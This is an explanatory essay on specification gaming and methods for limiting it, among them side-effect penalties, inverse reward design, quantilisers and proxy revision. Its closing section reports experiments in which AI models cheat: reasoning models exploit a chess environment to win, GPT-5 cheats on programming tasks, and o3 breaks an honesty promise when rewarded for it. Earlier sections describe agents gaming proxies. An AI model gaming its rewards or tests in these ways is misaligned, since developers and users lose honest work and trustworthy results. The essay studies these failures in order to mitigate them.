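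The successful agent had a perfect model of its environment and could look nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test, because it missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch. When the strength of the penalty, λ, was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

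### What counts as doing nothing?

The choice of baseline can create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues built an environment in which a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent receives a penalty when the diner eats the sushi, so it takes the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually did not interfere.

An alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. With this baseline, many versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

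The *stepwise* baseline avoids both failures by comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. The comparison has to include a forecast of later effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is not yet broken. The baseline also depends on inaction being harmless. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

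A lender using a side-effect penalty would also have to define "doing nothing". It could mean refusing every applicant, or keeping the existing loan officers and any prejudices they have, and the penalty would protect different people in each case. Side-effect penalties therefore suit a robot in a tidy room better than an institution whose current practice is part of the problem.

### Forbidding the exploits already found

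Constrained reinforcement learning limits a separately measured quantity while the agent pursues its reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a simple form of this method. A robot on a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so the robot earns as much for hiding dirt as for removing it.

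An agent trained on the sensor's score hid two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time an agent covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. An agent trained with these penalties covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches.

In this environment, the sensor's gain always equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of exploits. The first agent's gain of 2 came from no deliveries and two exploits. The second agent's gain of 3 came from two deliveries and one exploit, so it must have finished still holding a patch of dirt. If designers capped the number of exploits at *K*, true performance could never fall more than *K* below the sensor's gain. Osei proves this bound but trained the agent with a fixed penalty, not a hard cap.

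The penalty wasn't enough by itself. The second agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's results moved back towards their old level. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the penalty and the demonstrations. Osei also used only one fixed layout.

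The method's guarantee depends on a complete list of exploits. Such a list is possible when only three things can happen to the dirt, but in a real building a robot might push dirt behind a cupboard or block the sensor. Like the fairness constraints discussed earlier, this approach protects a value after someone has worked out how a system might sacrifice it.

### Treating the objective as evidence

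*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas most training treats it as a definition. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, and gives it a reward that favours dirt. The robot then reaches lava, which she never considered. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that treats the reward as a definition may drive in.

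The alternative is for the robot to ask which true goals would have led Alice to write this reward for the places she had in mind:

1. List possible true rewards, including some that penalise lava and some that don't.
2. For each one, work out how well Alice's stated reward would have served it in her training environment.
3. Give more probability to true rewards that it would have served well.
4. Choose a cautious plan for the new environment, given what remains uncertain.

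In the model, the probability that Alice writes a given reward rises exponentially with the true value of the behaviour it produces in training, at a rate that depends on how good a designer she is. Training contained no lava, so her reward works equally well there whether she wants the robot to avoid lava or seek it. The robot therefore learns nothing about the value of lava from her reward, and its beliefs about her goal reflect that uncertainty.

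To avoid the lava, the robot needs to be cautious as well as uncertain about the lava's value. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and the route across the lava takes 6 steps while the route around it takes 10. The robot thinks the lava is equally likely to be worth 10, 0 or −10 points. On average, the lava route scores −6 and the detour scores −10, so a robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because the lava route could score −16 while the detour would score −10.

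Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In their tests, treating the reward as evidence worked substantially better than taking it literally. They also designed harder tests in which the robot had no predefined category for lava and had to infer from raw sensor readings that it was somewhere new.

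The drawback is excessive caution, since a robot that avoids all unfamiliar ground will also avoid a new footbridge. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a follow-up, reduces the burden on the designer, who writes a separate reward for each training environment. The system then infers a single goal that could explain all of these rewards. Each extra environment can settle a question about the goal that the others left open.

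A more serious limit, as Krakovna and colleagues note, is that inverse reward design assumes the objective is reliable in the environments it was written for. It therefore protects only values that first become relevant in new situations. The boat in CoastRunners learned to circle the lagoon on the training course itself, so a system that assumed its designers had chosen a good reward for that course would infer that they wanted it to go round in circles. Similarly, the lender's objective already favoured unequal refusals on its training records.

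### Stopping early

The recommender's true utility rose before it fell, so a designer might simply optimise less. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can express the whole of what people want as a formula, and limited data and computing power mean that training never fully achieves even the stated objective.
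2. There is therefore always a gap between what the system does and what its developers intended. Under strong optimisation, the effect depends on how common very large gaps are compared with very good outcomes.
3. Developers can't measure this in advance, because the real goal isn't written down. So they can't know where further optimisation starts to do harm.
4. They should therefore stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit the capacity of the model so that it can't optimise beyond some point.

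The third step makes the fourth difficult, because developers can't know how large a margin to leave if they don't know where the harm begins. A cautious limit might give up most of the benefit, and a generous one might take effect only after the harm has begun. Maier and colleagues argue only that the harmful case is a "plausible default", which supports caution but doesn't establish that every system can reach the point where harm begins.

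Neth discusses a more modest rule he calls "chill optimization", which is to pursue the proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. The rule requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. It would stop the machine near the best state on the route through the recommender's states described earlier. But if the machine first discards diversity and well-being, true utility falls at once, and the rule would stop it before it had achieved anything.

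Even the direction of change can be hard to judge. The damage may appear years later, or something unrelated to the system may have caused it. The rule also works only if the system lets people switch it off. Neth still considers this an easier problem than working out the best proxy for every situation.

### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

A *quantiliser*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximising, limits optimisation in a way that comes with a guarantee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash.

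A quantiliser starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as the strategies that human traders use. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. If the proxy is profit and *q* is 1%, it uses a random strategy from the most profitable 1%.

The guarantee holds because choosing at random from the top fraction *q* makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and so multiplies expected harm by at most 1/*q*. For example, suppose 0.01% of ordinary strategies would cause a crash. In the worst case, all of them are in the top 1% and make up 1% of that group, so the chance of a crash rises from 0.01% to 1%.

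The table shows what happens as *q* gets smaller, if proxy scores follow a bell curve.

| Top fraction *q* | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the mean | Greatest possible chance of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (plain imitation) | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in *q* raises the limit on risk tenfold but adds less to the score than the last. Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues studied, has a similar limit, since picking the best of 100 answers makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

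The limit is most useful for harms that are rare in ordinary behaviour. If 5% of a bank's ordinary decisions treated a minority unfairly, a limit of 100 times that would be meaningless because it would exceed 100%. The limit also applies to each choice separately. A system that made 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of disaster, would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. To avoid this, a designer has to apply the method to whole plans instead of single steps.

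According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much unscored good an action can do. Without that limit, great benefits from some actions could offset equally great harms from others. The average would then look acceptable, even though the top-scoring actions might be the harmful ones. If unscored benefits and harms could both be unlimited, only plain imitation would have a guarantee.

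Carey also tested the method in three simulated environments with human demonstrations. The proxies were how far a car moved to the right, how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and the score in a pinball game that players can exploit by trapping the ball. In all three, the quantilisers achieved more of the true goal than agents that maximised the proxy.

The comparison with plain imitation was less encouraging. With *q* at 1%, the quantiliser clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and the pinball game. Pinball was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. One reason the results fell short of the theory is that the systems learned from a limited number of demonstrations and copied even those imperfectly.

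*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further problems. Someone has to supply a collection of actions that is safe on average, and estimate how much harm those actions do. Designers may also be tempted to keep lowering *q*, because performance seems to improve until the system suddenly fails. If a quantiliser builds a successor, nothing in particular would lead it to make that successor a quantiliser too.

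### Why weak incentives can be best

The economists Holmström and Milgrom modelled a workplace version of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure some tasks better than others. A bonus for a task that is easy to measure encourages work on it but draws effort away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller the best bonus is.

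In an invented example, two tasks are equally important, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The bonus increases total effort and shifts effort towards the measured task.

| Bonus | Total effort | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Total quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Moderate | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 4.65 |
| Strong | 14 | 13.9 | 0.1 | 4.10 |

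The strong bonus makes the employee work 40% more but leaves the employer worse off than no bonus would. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage can be the best arrangement. A school that cares about curiosity as well as test scores might therefore choose not to tie teachers' pay to test scores.

The argument assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. An untrained game-playing agent does nothing useful without a reward, so weakening its reward gains little. A language model trained on human writing is more like these people, because it can do much of a task before any reward training. Training such a model lightly on a narrow score could be better than training it heavily.

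### Revising the objective along the way

Designers can also change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a rule based on sensitivity, the true utility gained per unit of resources devoted to an attribute. At each stage, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy and holds the others fixed. The machine then moves resources from the least sensitive attribute to the most sensitive one.

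In the recommender, lower levels mean higher sensitivity. Starting from (3, 3, 6, 6), with some resources still unused, the rule works like this:

| Stage | Attributes in the proxy | Resulting state | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | (5.24, 3, 5.24, 6) | 19.49 |
| 2 | Engagement and well-being | (5.24, 4.74, 5.24, 4.74) | 19.97 |
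| 3 | Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 5.24, 4.74) | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

No single proxy with two attributes could have led to this state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the rule leads to the best feasible outcome if the compactness condition from their earlier theorem holds, returns diminish smoothly and the machine keeps the other attributes fixed.

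If the machine doesn't keep the attributes missing from the proxy fixed, it could, in the worst case, destroy a great deal of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. If the machine never wastes resources in this way, the designer can put the most sensitive attributes into the proxy and expect true utility to rise for a while. The designer then has to revise the proxy before the machine has moved too far, so the machine must not change the world faster than people can respond.

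Neth replies that the rule requires people to measure what they adopted proxies to avoid measuring. The objection applies at stage 2 of the example, where the proxy includes community well-being, which the designers had left out because it was extremely hard to measure. They would also have to know the sensitivity of every attribute at every stage, and that sensitivity depends on true utility.

I think Neth is right about the full rule, but designers could still use part of it. They only need to judge which attributes now matter most and least, not the exact value of each. Users might be able to say that they would give up some diversity for better conversations, even if nobody could put a number on either. Even if the platform could only keep well-being at 6 while trading off the other three attributes, true utility would still reach 19.86. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can help and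 mentions checking several proxies at once, though they might all miss the same value.

### Relying on the system's grasp of what people want

People often give each other incomplete instructions. Someone who asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight doesn't need to tell them not to steal a ticket. Language models have read a vast amount about how people expect one another to behave, so they may be able to fill such gaps from context. A designer could describe the kind of conduct they want, instead of listing every value, and rely on the model's judgement for the rest.

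Some developers use long documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, to guide how their models behave. These documents can set out priorities, give reasons for them and explain how to handle conflicts. Developers can use them to write training examples or grade a model's answers.

The document could ask the system to learn and satisfy people's preferences. Neth objects that this is no easier than constructing a proxy, because under standard assumptions, learning someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong target anyway. Preferences change over time and depend on context, and people often have no single scale for comparing the things they value.

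Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help agree on them. A lending system would then need to follow the standards for a good loan officer, which include treating applicants fairly and keeping their records confidential, but it wouldn't need to account for everything that people care about.

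Standards for a role can also cover how a system achieves a result. Marklund and colleagues call a reward *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes. If the only scored outcome is winning a chess game, a system earns the same reward whether it wins by skill or by tampering with the board, but a rule of fair play forbids the tampering.

One main objection is that people disagree about what the standards mean. Maier and colleagues note that different cultures interpret even truthfulness differently. The other is that a document has no effect on a model until developers use it in training. If they do this by rewarding answers that a grader approves, the grader's judgement becomes another proxy.

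The strategy also depends on models acting on what they know, and the evidence for this is mixed. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had to beat a chess engine. Once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. Their training data surely included enough about chess for them to recognise this as cheating.

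Stating a limit explicitly sometimes helps. Stricter instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on Zhong and colleagues' short programming problems, but it still cheated on more than half of the tasks from large software projects. If a model often breaks an explicit rule on long tasks, it is hard to be confident that it will respect a rule nobody has mentioned.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 more clearly separates knowing what developers want from being motivated to do it. Late in a training run without safety training, the model usually broke its promise to be honest if it believed that the grader rewarded breaking it, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. A better understanding of what its developers wanted would therefore not have fixed the problem.

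Models also differ in how consistently they follow such limits, which suggests that training can improve this. In Gui's tests, several models looked for an existing fix when they got stuck, but Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did.

All these experiments put models under pressure, so they can't show how often models stay within unstated limits in everyday work. A more direct test would give a model ordinary tasks that include a shortcut most people would consider unacceptable. Researchers would separately ask the same model whether the shortcut was acceptable. If it answered no but took the shortcut anyway, the designers would need to change what training rewards, because adding rules would only repeat information the model already had.
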